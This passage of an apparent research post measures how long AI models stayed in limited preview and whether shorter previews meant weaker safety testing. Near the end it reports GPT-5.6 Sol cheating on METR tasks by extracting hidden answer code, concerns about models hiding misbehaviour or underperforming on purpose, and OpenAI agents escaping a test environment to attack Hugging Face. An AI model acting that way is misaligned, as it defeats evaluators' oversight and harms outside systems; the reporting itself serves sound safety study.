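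OpenAI originally planned to admit up to 100 developers through an application process. It scaled back the release after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and artists, and by the time of the announcement it had shared the tool with only about ten developers, according to The Japan Times (2024). This is good evidence of a safety motive, because OpenAI made the preview smaller in response to outside advice.

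A lack of computing capacity is unlikely to explain why OpenAI withheld Voice Engine's ability to copy new voices. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) disclosed that the model had powered ChatGPT's voice mode since September 2023 and a set of ready-made voices for developers since November 2023. OpenAI was therefore already running Voice Engine for the public, but only with the voices of actors it had chosen.

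The preview brought OpenAI some good publicity. Its announcement described a health worker training programme in Kenya and doctors who had restored the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour. But OpenAI also used the announcement to urge banks to stop using voices to confirm customers' identities, which a company interested only in promoting its product would be unlikely to do.

OpenAI's restraint also put it at a competitive disadvantage, since several start-ups were already selling voice cloning. It may also have protected the public less, because people OpenAI turned away could go to a competitor. Competition has continued since. According to its documentation, xAI, another AI company, lets users create up to 30 custom voices for free through its website but requires a business plan to create them through the API.

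OpenAI said in 2024 that any wide release of synthetic voice technology should include a check that the original speaker had knowingly added their voice, and a list of prominent people whose voices the system would refuse to copy. These conditions are much easier to verify than a promise to release a model when it is safe.

BGR pointed out that OpenAI still hadn't released Voice Engine more than a year after announcing it. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" to a product called Custom Voices. But OpenAI still limited it to eligible customers, who had to contact its sales team or their account director, and said this was to ensure safe use.

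In October 2026, OpenAI still let only eligible customers create voices from recordings, according to its documentation. The speaker must record a set statement of consent, and the voice in that recording must match the sample. Any API customer can create a voice from a written description, which doesn't require a recording of a real person.

The documentation doesn't mention Voice Engine, so Custom Voices may use a newer model. If the two count as the same feature, its preview had not ended by October 2026, after more than 900 days, compared with 525 days for GPT-3.

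OpenAI now has a consent check much like the one it called for in 2024, but it still restricts access to its voice cloner. It may consider the check too weak, since a fraudster might be able to fake the consent recording with another company's voice cloner. It may also prefer to sell the feature to large customers. The documentation doesn't define an "eligible" customer, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is screening for trustworthiness or for size. Safety was clearly the main motive for restricting access in 2024, but sales may now be a motive too.

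### Scoring four earlier previews

The same questions give the following scores for GPT-2, GPT-3, DALL·E 2 and GPT-4's API.

| Preview | Safety | Computing capacity | Marketing | Most important evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Main | Unlikely | Contributing | Partners studied misuse, but journalists tried the full model first |
| GPT-3 | Main | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | OpenAI reviewed applications and added safeguards, but gave no figures on capacity |
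| DALL·E 2 | Main | Contributing | Cannot be told | Outside testers advised a limited release, and OpenAI later cut the free allowance |
| GPT-4 API | Unlikely | Main | Cannot be told | OpenAI tied admissions to capacity while selling the same model through ChatGPT |

Limited computing capacity is unlikely to explain the delay in releasing GPT-2, because OpenAI published the weights and people ran the model on their own computers, so each extra user cost OpenAI almost nothing. OpenAI also had no GPT-2 product to sell, so the delay cost it little revenue. The safety score depends on OpenAI's work with partners and its published research.

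It is unclear whether marketing was a reason for DALL·E 2's limited preview. The first 200 users included artists, whose pictures helped to advertise the product. But OpenAI also needed people who would use the image generator in varied ways, and artists were an obvious choice for that too.

The low safety score for GPT-4's API is open to question. OpenAI could have considered the API more dangerous than ChatGPT, since an API makes it easier to produce text automatically and in large volumes. But the company attributed the waitlist to limited capacity. This explanation is fairly credible, because companies seldom have a motive to blame a shortage for a delay they could have presented as a precaution.

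GPT-3 is the case that careful judges are most likely to disagree about. One might accept the score in the table because OpenAI reviewed each product, added safeguards before it ended the waitlist, and kept tens of thousands of applicants waiting, many of whom might have paid. Each of these facts fits a safety motive, and none clearly contradicts it.

The other judge might answer "cannot be told" for all three motives. One safeguard, a set of models that followed instructions better, also made GPT-3 a better product. GPT-3 was expensive to run, so OpenAI may have needed time to make it cheaper or acquire more computers. In that case, OpenAI lost little revenue by making applicants wait.

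Both judges would use the same facts, but the first accepts a company's explanation if the company's actions fit it, while the second wants evidence that rules out the alternatives. They could settle the matter with OpenAI's records of spare computing capacity in 2020 and 2021. If the company had many idle chips while applicants were waiting, the second judge would have to give the safety explanation more credit.

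## Calculating whether the intervals shrank

GPT-2, GPT-3 and DALL·E 2 spent an average of 321 days in limited preview. Adding ChatGPT, which opened to everyone on its first day, lowers the average to 241 days, even though none of the three previews got shorter. The average can fall because a smaller share of models have a preview, because previews get shorter, or both, so the share and the length have to be measured separately.

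### The combined record

The main calculation includes launches between 2019 and 2025 of new models that were at or near the best of their kind. A family of models announced on the same day counts once, represented by its most capable model, so o3-mini is excluded. Products, added features and second channels appear in the table but not in the main calculation, because their dates are not those of a new model's launch. ChatGPT counts as a model because it gave the public its first access to a new chat version of GPT-3.5.

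The main calculation includes image, video and voice generators, even though they aren't general-purpose models, because they account for several of the longest previews. A separate calculation leaves them out.

Google removed the waitlist for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a text model, on 9 April 2024, according to Willison (2024), who thought that Europe and the UK were still excluded. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* dates the model to February, so the preview lasted at most 68 days and probably at least 40.

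| Launch | Kind | Preview began | Open to everyone | Days | Main motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | Text | 14 Feb 2019 | 5 Nov 2019 | 264 | Safety |
| GPT-3 | Text | 11 Jun 2020 | 18 Nov 2021 | 525 | Safety |
| GitHub Copilot | Product | 29 Jun 2021 | 21 Jun 2022 | 357 | Cannot be told |
| DALL·E 2 | Image | 6 Apr 2022 | 28 Sep 2022 | 175 | Safety |
| ChatGPT | Text | – | 30 Nov 2022 | 0 | – |
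| Claude, through Poe | Text | Dec 2022 | 3 Feb 2023 | 34–64 | Cannot be told |
| Bard | Product | 6 Feb 2023 | 10 May 2023 | 93 | Cannot be told |
| Bing Chat | Product | 7 Feb 2023 | 4 May 2023 | 86 | Cannot be told |
| LLaMA | Text | 24 Feb 2023 | Leaked 3 Mar 2023 | 7 or more | Cannot be told |
| GPT-4 | Text | – | 14 Mar 2023 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4's API | Channel | 14 Mar 2023 | 6–31 Jul 2023 | 114–139 | Computing capacity |
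| GPT-4 Turbo | Text | – | Nov 2023 | 0 | – |
| Sora | Video | 15 Feb 2024 | 9 Dec 2024 | 298 | Safety and computing capacity |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Text | Feb 2024 | 9 Apr 2024 | 40–68 | Cannot be told |
| Claude 3 Opus | Text | – | 4 Mar 2024 | 0 | – |
| Voice Engine | Voice | 29 Mar 2024 | Still limited in Oct 2026 | Over 900 | Safety |
| GPT-4o | Text | – | 13 May 2024 | 0 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, longer input | Feature | 14 May 2024 | 27 Jun 2024 | 44 | Cannot be told |
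| o3 | Text | 20 Dec 2024 | 16 Apr 2025 | 117 at most | Partly safety |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Text | – | 20 Jan 2025 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.5 | Text | – | 27 Feb 2025 | 0 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | – | 25 Mar 2025 | 0 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Feature | 20 May 2025 | 1 Aug 2025 | 73 at most | Safety |
| Claude Opus 4 | Text | – | 22 May 2025 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 | Text | – | 7 Aug 2025 | 0 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Text | – | 18 Nov 2025 | 0 | – |
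| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Feature | 18 Nov 2025 | 4 Dec 2025 | 16 at most | Safety |

Twenty of these launches are models. The calculations use the midpoint where the table gives a range (49 days for Claude and 54 for Gemini 1.5 Pro) and the maximum where it gives a maximum.

### Fewer previews or shorter ones

The average interval is the share of launches that had a preview multiplied by the average length of those previews. For the four models up to and including ChatGPT, that is 75% of 321 days, or 241 days.

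| Models | Number | Share with a preview | Average preview, days | Average over all launches, days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to ChatGPT | 4 | 75% | 321 | 241 |
| After ChatGPT, without LLaMA and Voice Engine | 14 | 29% | 130 | 37 |
| After ChatGPT, with Voice Engine at 900 days | 15 | 33% | 284 | 95 |

The second row leaves out the two previews that no company decision has ended. Without them, the average wait fell from 241 days to 37. Changes in the share of launches with a preview and in the length of previews contributed about equally to this drop. The average would have fallen to 92 days if only the share had changed, and to 97 days if only the length had changed.

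Whether previews got much shorter depends on whether Voice Engine, an unreleased voice cloner, is included. With it, the average wait falls from 241 days to 95, almost entirely because of the smaller share of previews. Shorter previews alone would have lowered the average only to 213 days.

Comparing two cases can suggest either that previews stayed long or that they got shorter, depending on the pair chosen. OpenAI's o3 took up to 117 days to become generally available, about as long as the 114 days that paying developers had waited for GPT-4's API two years earlier. Sora's 298 days exceed GPT-2's 264. But the interval fell from 525 days for GPT-3 to about 54 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

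Comparing one company's models over time is fairer. OpenAI held previews for three of its four models up to ChatGPT and three of its eight models after it. The earlier previews lasted 175, 264 and 525 days, and the later ones 117, 298 and more than 900. OpenAI held previews for a smaller share of its models after ChatGPT, but there is no sign that the previews became shorter. The short previews after ChatGPT came from Anthropic, Google and Meta, which have no earlier models in the table, so much of the apparent shortening comes from adding new companies.

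Even these comparisons are less precise than they look. OpenAI changed both Sora and o3 before releasing them, so their intervals measure how long the public waited for a model of that name, but overstate how long outsiders used the version that was released. People in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area waited longer still for Sora, according to OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024).

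### Previews that haven't ended

An open interval, where the model is still in preview, gives only a minimum length. Leaving it out discards the previews most likely to be long, while treating it as finished understates its length. A company's planned end date can't replace the missing one either, because a preview can outlast the plan. OpenAI first offered the GPT-3 API as a free two-month private beta, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020), but kept the waitlist for more than 17 months.

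Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They commonly use the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. For previews, it estimates S(t), the share still running after t days:

S(t) = the product of (1 − d/n) over every ending time up to t

Here d is the number of previews that ended on a given day, and n is the number still running just before that day. A preview that has not yet ended counts in n for as long as it has been observed, but never in d.

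The two Deep Think previews lasted 16 and 73 days, the o3 preview lasted 117, and the Sora preview lasted 298. In a hypothetical fifth case, the preview is still open after 400 days.

| Day | Still running (n) | Ended (d) | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.8 |
| 73 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.6 |
| 117 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.4 |
| 298 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.2 |

The median is the day S(t) drops below one half, here day 117. Without the open preview, the median of the other four is 95 days, halfway between 73 and 117. Voice Engine is a real fifth case, and using its 900 days instead of 400 doesn't change the median, because both figures are longer than all the others.

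LLaMA's preview is harder to classify because the model leaked after seven days. In the calculation, LLaMA counts among the models still in preview until day 7 and is then removed, without the leak counting as the end of a preview. The median for the six models after ChatGPT that had a preview is again 117 days, compared with 264 for the three earlier ones. Counting the leak as a normal end of preview would lower the later group's median to 86 days.

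The method assumes that an open preview is as likely to end soon as any other preview that has run for the same time. That is doubtful for Voice Engine, which OpenAI kept restricted because it considered wide release risky. Beyond 298 days, the estimate depends on that one preview, so it is almost uninformative.

### Errors that create or hide a trend

Lists of finished previews are biased towards short ones in the most recent period. Suppose that half of all previews last 30 days and half last 300, year after year. Someone who lists the previews that began in the past six months and have finished will find only the 30-day ones, and may conclude that companies have sped up.

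This bias could have affected Gemini 3 Deep Think. Its preview began on 18 November 2025, so a list of finished previews compiled at the end of that year could have included it only if the preview had lasted 43 days or less. A preview as long as GPT-2's that began on the same day would have ended in August 2026. Following the launches of 2025 until October 2026 therefore removes most of the bias. However, a preview as long as GPT-3's that began on the same day would still be open, and a list of only finished releases would omit it.

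**Mixing kinds of model** makes the fall in preview length for text models look smaller and hides a rise for image, video and voice generators. Leaving out LLaMA, the previews of text models averaged 395 days up to ChatGPT and 73 days after it. OpenAI's previews of its generators lasted 175 days for DALL·E 2, 298 for Sora and more than 900 for Voice Engine. That rise is weak evidence about generators in general, since these three are in the table largely because their previews were well known.

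**Following labels** would turn many same-day launches into previews, including GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The share of models with a preview would then be 100% up to ChatGPT and 69% after it, instead of 75% and 38% (counting LLaMA and Voice Engine).

### Other rules for what counts

The table below recalculates the result under different rules. It uses Kaplan–Meier medians, so it can include LLaMA and Voice Engine.

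| What counts | Share with a preview, up to ChatGPT | Share after | Median preview, up to ChatGPT | Median after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 3 of 4 | 6 of 16 | 264 days | 117 days |
| Text models only | 2 of 3 | 4 of 14 | 395 days | 54 days |
| OpenAI's models only | 3 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 264 days | 298 days |
| Models, products, features and channels | – | – | 311 days | 86 days |
| Previews with a safety motive, features included | – | – | 264 days | 117 days |
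| Previews with a safety motive, models only | – | – | 264 days | 298 days |

Three rows have no shares because companies release many features without a preview, and nobody has listed them all. The last row matches OpenAI's row because the only later models whose previews had a clear safety motive are Sora, Voice Engine and o3, all from OpenAI.

Whether safety previews became shorter therefore depends on whether Deep Think counts. Including Google's two previews of the mode lowers the median from 298 days to 117. It is reasonable to exclude Deep Think because it is a setting on a model that was already public, but also reasonable to include it because Google held it back for the same kind of safety evaluation that a new model might get.

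Some disputed dates matter less. If GPT-4's interval is 35 days, because some people had already been using it through Bing, the average for all later launches rises from 37 days to 40. Using the 119-day wait for Anthropic's own chatbot instead of the wait on Poe raises the average to 42. If Bing Chat opened after 37 days instead of 86, the median for all models, products, features and channels drops from 86 days to 73.

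A smaller share of launches had a preview after ChatGPT than before it, under every rule that allows a comparison. Ten of the 16 later models were generally available on the first day, so the median interval for that group is zero no matter how long Voice Engine stays restricted.

Even this fall in the share could partly be luck. If someone drew four of the 20 models at random, at least three of the four would have had a preview about 22% of the time.

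The same test can be run on the length of the previews. Seven previews of models have finished, which gives 35 ways to pick three. Only three of those picks (9%) have an average of at least 321 days, the average for GPT-2, GPT-3 and DALL·E 2. Adding Voice Engine at 900 days raises this to 24 of 56 picks (43%). The series is too small to show whether previews became shorter.

These percentages also depend on the 20 models being a fair sample, which they aren't. Their launches are well known, and every model up to ChatGPT came from OpenAI.

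### Published datasets and earlier measurements

Several researchers have compiled AI release dates, but usually only one per model, which isn't enough to calculate an interval. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) lists the dates on which companies announced 47 models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, records when a model came out and how people can access it, but not when a limited preview began.

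*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of the release of model weights, proposes recording four events for each model: when it is announced, when hosted access starts, when its weights are published, and when a particular kind of user can run it. This would be a clear improvement, but measuring preview intervals would need a fifth event, because a single date for hosted access doesn't distinguish a release to 200 invited artists from a release to the general public.

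Solaiman's 2023 survey, which is closer to the question, charted how developers first released their models and found that closed and limited releases of language models had become more common since GPT-2. OpenAI restricted access without closing it completely more often than any other company. This doesn't contradict the fall in previews after ChatGPT, because the survey ended in early 2023 and measured how much of a model people could get, not how long they waited. A company that keeps its weights private and sells access to everyone on the first day is only partly open by Solaiman's measure, but its preview interval is zero.

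The nearest existing compilation, by miclchen, records how long outside evaluators had access to models before release. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. The testing period can be long even where the preview interval is zero.

One informed judgement agrees with the direction of the main result. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that companies now tend to release models soon after they finish training and evaluating them, mostly because of competition. It contrasts this with GPT-4's long wait after training and with o1, an earlier reasoning model that OpenAI kept secret for ten months. Those delays came before any public preview, so the intervals here don't include them.

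*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) helps correct for the bias towards famous cases. It counts the flagship text models launched by seven companies, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023, and finds 8 launches that year, 12 in 2024 and 24 in 2025. The combined table has one finished text preview for each of those years: Claude, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o3. If Segreto's list includes all three, at least 1 of the 8 launches in 2023 involved a preview, as did at least 1 of the 12 in 2024 and 1 of the 24 in 2025.

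By this count, the number of previews didn't fall. The share fell because companies launched three times as many models. Segreto attributes part of the faster pace to companies releasing smaller updates between their major models. A company has less reason to hold a preview for a small update, so the falling share may partly reflect more small updates rather than less careful launches.

### The pace of new models

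A nine-month preview takes up much more of a model's useful life if its successor arrives after one year instead of three. The next table compares the lengths of five previews with the time until the same company's next major version.

| Preview | Length, days | Next version | Days from start of preview to next version | Preview as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 264 | GPT-3 | 483 | 55% |
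| GPT-3 | 525 | GPT-4 | 1,006 | 52% |
| GPT-4's API | 114–139 | GPT-4 Turbo | 232–261 | 44–60% |
| o3 | 117 | GPT-5 | 230 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 73 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 182 | 40% |

The previews lasted from 73 to 525 days, but each took up roughly half the time before the next version. As a share of that time, previews hardly shrank between 2019 and 2025. They got shorter in days because new versions came sooner.

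But the result depends on what counts as the next version. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, another large model, 69 days after it demonstrated o3, while o3 was still in preview. Segreto found that the average gap between OpenAI's flagship launches fell from 103 days in 2024 to 52 days in 2025, while Anthropic's fell from 116 days to 55. The 117-day preview of o3 was about as long as OpenAI's average gap in 2024 and more than twice as long as its average gap in 2025.

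A preview as long as GPT-2's would have made little commercial sense for GPT-5. It would have lasted until 28 April 2026, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which Epoch AI dates to 13 November and 11 December 2025. A preview as long as GPT-3's would have continued past 11 December 2026, when OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 in its API, 491 days after launch.

Sora did go through a long preview, which took up more than a third of the time between its first release and its withdrawal. It was in preview for 298 days, when nobody could buy it, and then available for 503 days until OpenAI withdrew it in April 2026.

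## Whether a shorter preview means less safety testing

Critics of same-day launches can argue that a shorter preview gives a limited group of outsiders less time with the model, so they find fewer of its faults. More people would then run into the remaining faults when the model opens to everyone.

A shorter preview means less safety testing for some launches, but a model can have a long testing window even without a preview. The number of people using the model can also matter more than how many weeks the preview lasts.

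### Testing windows and previews

GPT-4 had a preview interval of zero but one of the longest known testing windows. Starting in August 2022, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear risk. The experts tried to make early versions misbehave, and OpenAI used their findings to retrain the model and improve its monitoring. Some compared GPT-4 with search engines for research on weapons, and sometimes finished several hours sooner with GPT-4.

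OpenAI has given two figures for how long this work took. In the first version of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it wrote that it had spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before the launch. It later changed this to six months and added that some safety work had started earlier. Early August to 14 March is a little over seven months, which doesn't exactly match either figure. Counting only to 7 February, when people began using an early version through Bing, gives about six.

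The reverse happened with o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Its preview lasted up to 117 days, but METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, worked on it for three weeks at most. METR was only one of the groups that tested o3, so the comparison between the two models is rough, but it shows that the length of a preview is not a reliable measure of how thoroughly a model was tested.

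OpenAI spent the months before GPT-4's launch looking for faults in the model and studying how the launch might affect its rivals. It worried about pushing them into a race that would lower safety standards, so it recruited people with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how the launch's timing, publicity and business model would affect that race. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the pressure on rivals to speed up, and that a quieter launch than GPT-3's would too. OpenAI went ahead without the extra delay and didn't explain why in its system card. It described the launch as a balance between limiting risk, allowing useful applications and learning from use.

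If the forecasters were right, a delay can improve safety even when testers find nothing new during it, and a company that shortens the wait loses this benefit however good its tests are. But OpenAI called its forecasting methods experimental, and nobody can check the prediction because the delay never happened.

### Reports of rushed testing

The testing window seems to have shrunk after GPT-4. On 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that testers feared the company was rushing out its technology. Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a repost of a ZDNET article, reported that eight OpenAI employees and outside testers said they had "just days" for evaluations that would once have taken several months. Some had less than a week. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests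 in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that one current tester called this "reckless" and said OpenAI should be getting more cautious.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had sped up its evaluations and that the versions it tested were nearly identical to those it released, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well.

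Automation is a good answer to the testers' complaint that testing takes fewer days, because a computer can run existing tests faster. It doesn't answer their complaint that testing has become less thorough, because people still need time to think of new tests. The eight people were anonymous, and outsiders can't tell which tests each of them had in mind.

One model can have several testing windows. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week. But according to dates that miclchen collected, outside experts looked for faults in GPT-4o from early March, about ten weeks before its launch on 13 May, until late June. Both accounts can be correct because they concern different tests. OpenAI published the results in the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, 87 days after the launch.

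Outside evaluators' statements are a better guide because they include the model's name and usually the dates. The next table uses miclchen's compilation, which includes only models for which someone disclosed the length of testing. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, and SecureBio is a non-profit that tests for biological risks.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time with the model |
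|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | A week or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
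| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

All of these windows are much shorter than the six months or more that OpenAI spent on GPT-4, but they didn't steadily shrink after that. METR had about a week with each of the first three models and two to three weeks with each of the next three. After o3's release, METR said it had tested the model "in a relatively short time", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model* reported TechCrunch's later clarification that METR hadn't meant it had less time than for o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model.

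The access windows from 2026 are shorter, but different evaluators had them, so they don't show that METR's access got shorter. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it described its access in detail but didn't say how many days it had.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. METR first got access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 28 days before release, or about 20 business days. Most of the other windows in the table were half as long or less. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise found that evaluators rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch.

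### What evaluators can do in one to three weeks

Testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). They can run existing tests and try familiar tricks, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or repeat those that failed for technical reasons. This makes false negatives likely, meaning that testers miss a dangerous capability the model has.

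METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, shows how quickly testing time passes. METR received an early version on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR that the second version was final. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. The evaluation took two weeks, but METR collected most of its published results after the warning.

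Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before Anthropic launched the model. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected to need a significant amount of time to develop the right experiments.

More time wouldn't solve every problem, however. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, judged by how long they take human experts. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if such attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR didn't consider either figure reliable.

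METR also worried about what future models might learn from OpenAI's efforts to correct bad behaviour. A model that cheats less in tests may have improved, or it may have become better at avoiding detection. METR wrote that evaluators can't tell which has happened from a traditional pre-launch test, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

A short evaluation with good access can therefore reveal more than a long one without it. In its three weeks with GPT-5, METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning, which helped it judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about the model, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). METR had six days with o1-preview and could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

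GPT-4's safety testing had gaps even though the testing window was long. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. It found early versions ineffective at this, but it couldn't train the model further for the task and never tested the version that OpenAI released. That version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, both relevant to what ARC was testing. ARC called its testing "insufficient for many reasons", according to the Federation of American Scientists.

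A longer window can make test results less representative of the released model. Companies keep changing their models, so a version that testers receive 20 business days before launch may differ more from the released one than a version they receive in the last week. OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on the launch version of GPT-4 on 10 March 2023, four days before its public release.

### Days and exposure

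The length of a preview is also a poor measure of how much people use the model. Jang's total for DALL·E 2's first six weeks, just over 3 million images, averages about 71,000 a day. By the time OpenAI ended the waitlist in September, users were making over 2 million a day, enough to match the first six weeks' output in about a day and a half.

This difference affects which faults a preview can reveal. If a fault appears at random in a share p of all images, the chance of seeing it at least once in n images is:

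1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The next table applies this to DALL·E 2, using 500,000 images for one week of the preview, 3 million for six weeks of it, and 14 million for one week at September's rate.

| How often the fault appears | One week of preview | Six weeks of preview | One week at September's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 image in 100,000 | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 39% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
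| 1 in 10 million | 5% | 26% | 75% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.5% | 3% | 13% |

The critics' argument holds for a fault that appears once in a million images, because cutting the preview from six weeks to one lowers the chance of finding it from 95% to 39%. But a common fault would almost certainly come up in the first week, and a very rare one would probably stay hidden however long the preview lasted. Even after a full year at the early pace, the chance of seeing a fault that appears once in 100 million images would be only 23%. A company has to give more people access to find such faults.

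A wide launch reveals rare faults sooner, but more people encounter them before they are fixed. Suppose OpenAI needed a week to fix a fault that appeared once in a million images. At September's rate, the first case would appear after about half a day, and 14 more would follow before the repair. At the preview's rate, the first case would take about two weeks to appear, but on average only half a case would follow before the repair.

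The same is true of misuse. At the preview's rate of confirmed violations per image (at most about 450 violations in six weeks), 2 million images a day would include up to 300 violations. The real rate in September could have been lower, because OpenAI had improved its filters, or higher, because OpenAI didn't know most of the new users.

These calculations probably make small previews look better than they are. A fault appears only if someone asks for the kind of image that triggers it, and trusted users are less likely to ask for harmful images. OpenAI had also asked them not to share realistic faces, so they were unlikely to discover all the ways a fraudster might use such pictures.

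To compare two previews fairly, one would need to know how many users each had, how much they used the model and what they were allowed to do with it. Companies rarely publish all of this. Judged by length alone, a two-week preview with a million users could look less careful than a six-month preview with 200, although the shorter one would probably reveal more faults.

### The case for short previews

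Automated tests let a company check every new model quickly and without recruiting testers. OpenAI built tests that measured how often GPT-4 produced material such as hate speech or advice on self-harm, so that it could compare versions during training. But such tests only detect the kinds of faults their designers thought of, and GPT-3's early users misused it in many ways that OpenAI hadn't expected.

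Earlier safety work carries over when a new model is similar to the last one. OpenAI built on its evaluations and safeguards for GPT-4 when it prepared GPT-4o. METR had already studied GPT-5 for three weeks and concluded that further small improvements were unlikely to create the dangers it was looking for. In its two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it therefore mainly needed to check that the new model was a small improvement.

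Testing a model briefly because the last one was safe works only while each model is a small advance on the last, so a company that does this needs a way to notice when the next one is very different. METR limited its conclusion to the following six months and could not rule out a sudden jump in ability. It also relied on statements from OpenAI that it had not independently verified, including that no known evidence contradicted METR's main results.

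The argument for correcting faults after launch is strongest when the faults are hard to find any other way. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. It planned to rely instead on rules against political campaigning and on monitoring how people used its models (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). A safety researcher outside the company called this reasonable, partly because persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive.

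Both could be right. A laboratory test can't easily reproduce an election campaign, but monitoring detects propaganda only after someone has used the model to produce it, and perhaps after people have read it.

Correcting a fault also depends on the company noticing it and on outsiders being able to check the company's work. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Without a report, the public can't tell whether a company tested quickly or hardly tested at all.

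Some harm also can't be undone. If a model gives someone usable instructions for a biological weapon, withdrawing the model the next day won't take those instructions back. A longer preview with ordinary users wouldn't help much to find this danger, because very few of them would ask for such instructions and those who did would have reason to hide it. Specialists have to look for these dangers before the model reaches any users. For the most serious possible harms, a shorter testing window is therefore more worrying than a shorter preview.

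### Harm before any launch

A model can harm the public before the company releases it, contrary to what the critics' argument assumes. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a testing environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company (Fortune, 2026). A longer preview would not have prevented this, because the models caused the damage during internal testing. Delaying a launch can increase this risk if the company keeps using the model in the meantime.

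*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies, with access similar to that of employees. METR first tried this in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitored its own agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, but had less success because they couldn't question the model involved or directly examine important technical data.

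The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to admit such evaluators. Charnock and Williams want them to work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. Evaluators with that access could start new tests whenever they found something suspicious, instead of fitting them into the last days before a launch.

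## Forecasting the next interval, checked against 2026

In December 2025, the best guess for the next frontier model was a same-day launch. Of the seven 2025 models in the combined table, only o3 had gone to a limited group first.

### The forecast at the end of 2025

A plain percentage makes a poor forecast when the list of past launches is short. If none of the last eight launches had a preview, the percentage is zero, which would make a preview at the next one impossible. The rule of succession, which goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, avoids this:

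chance that the next launch is staged = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

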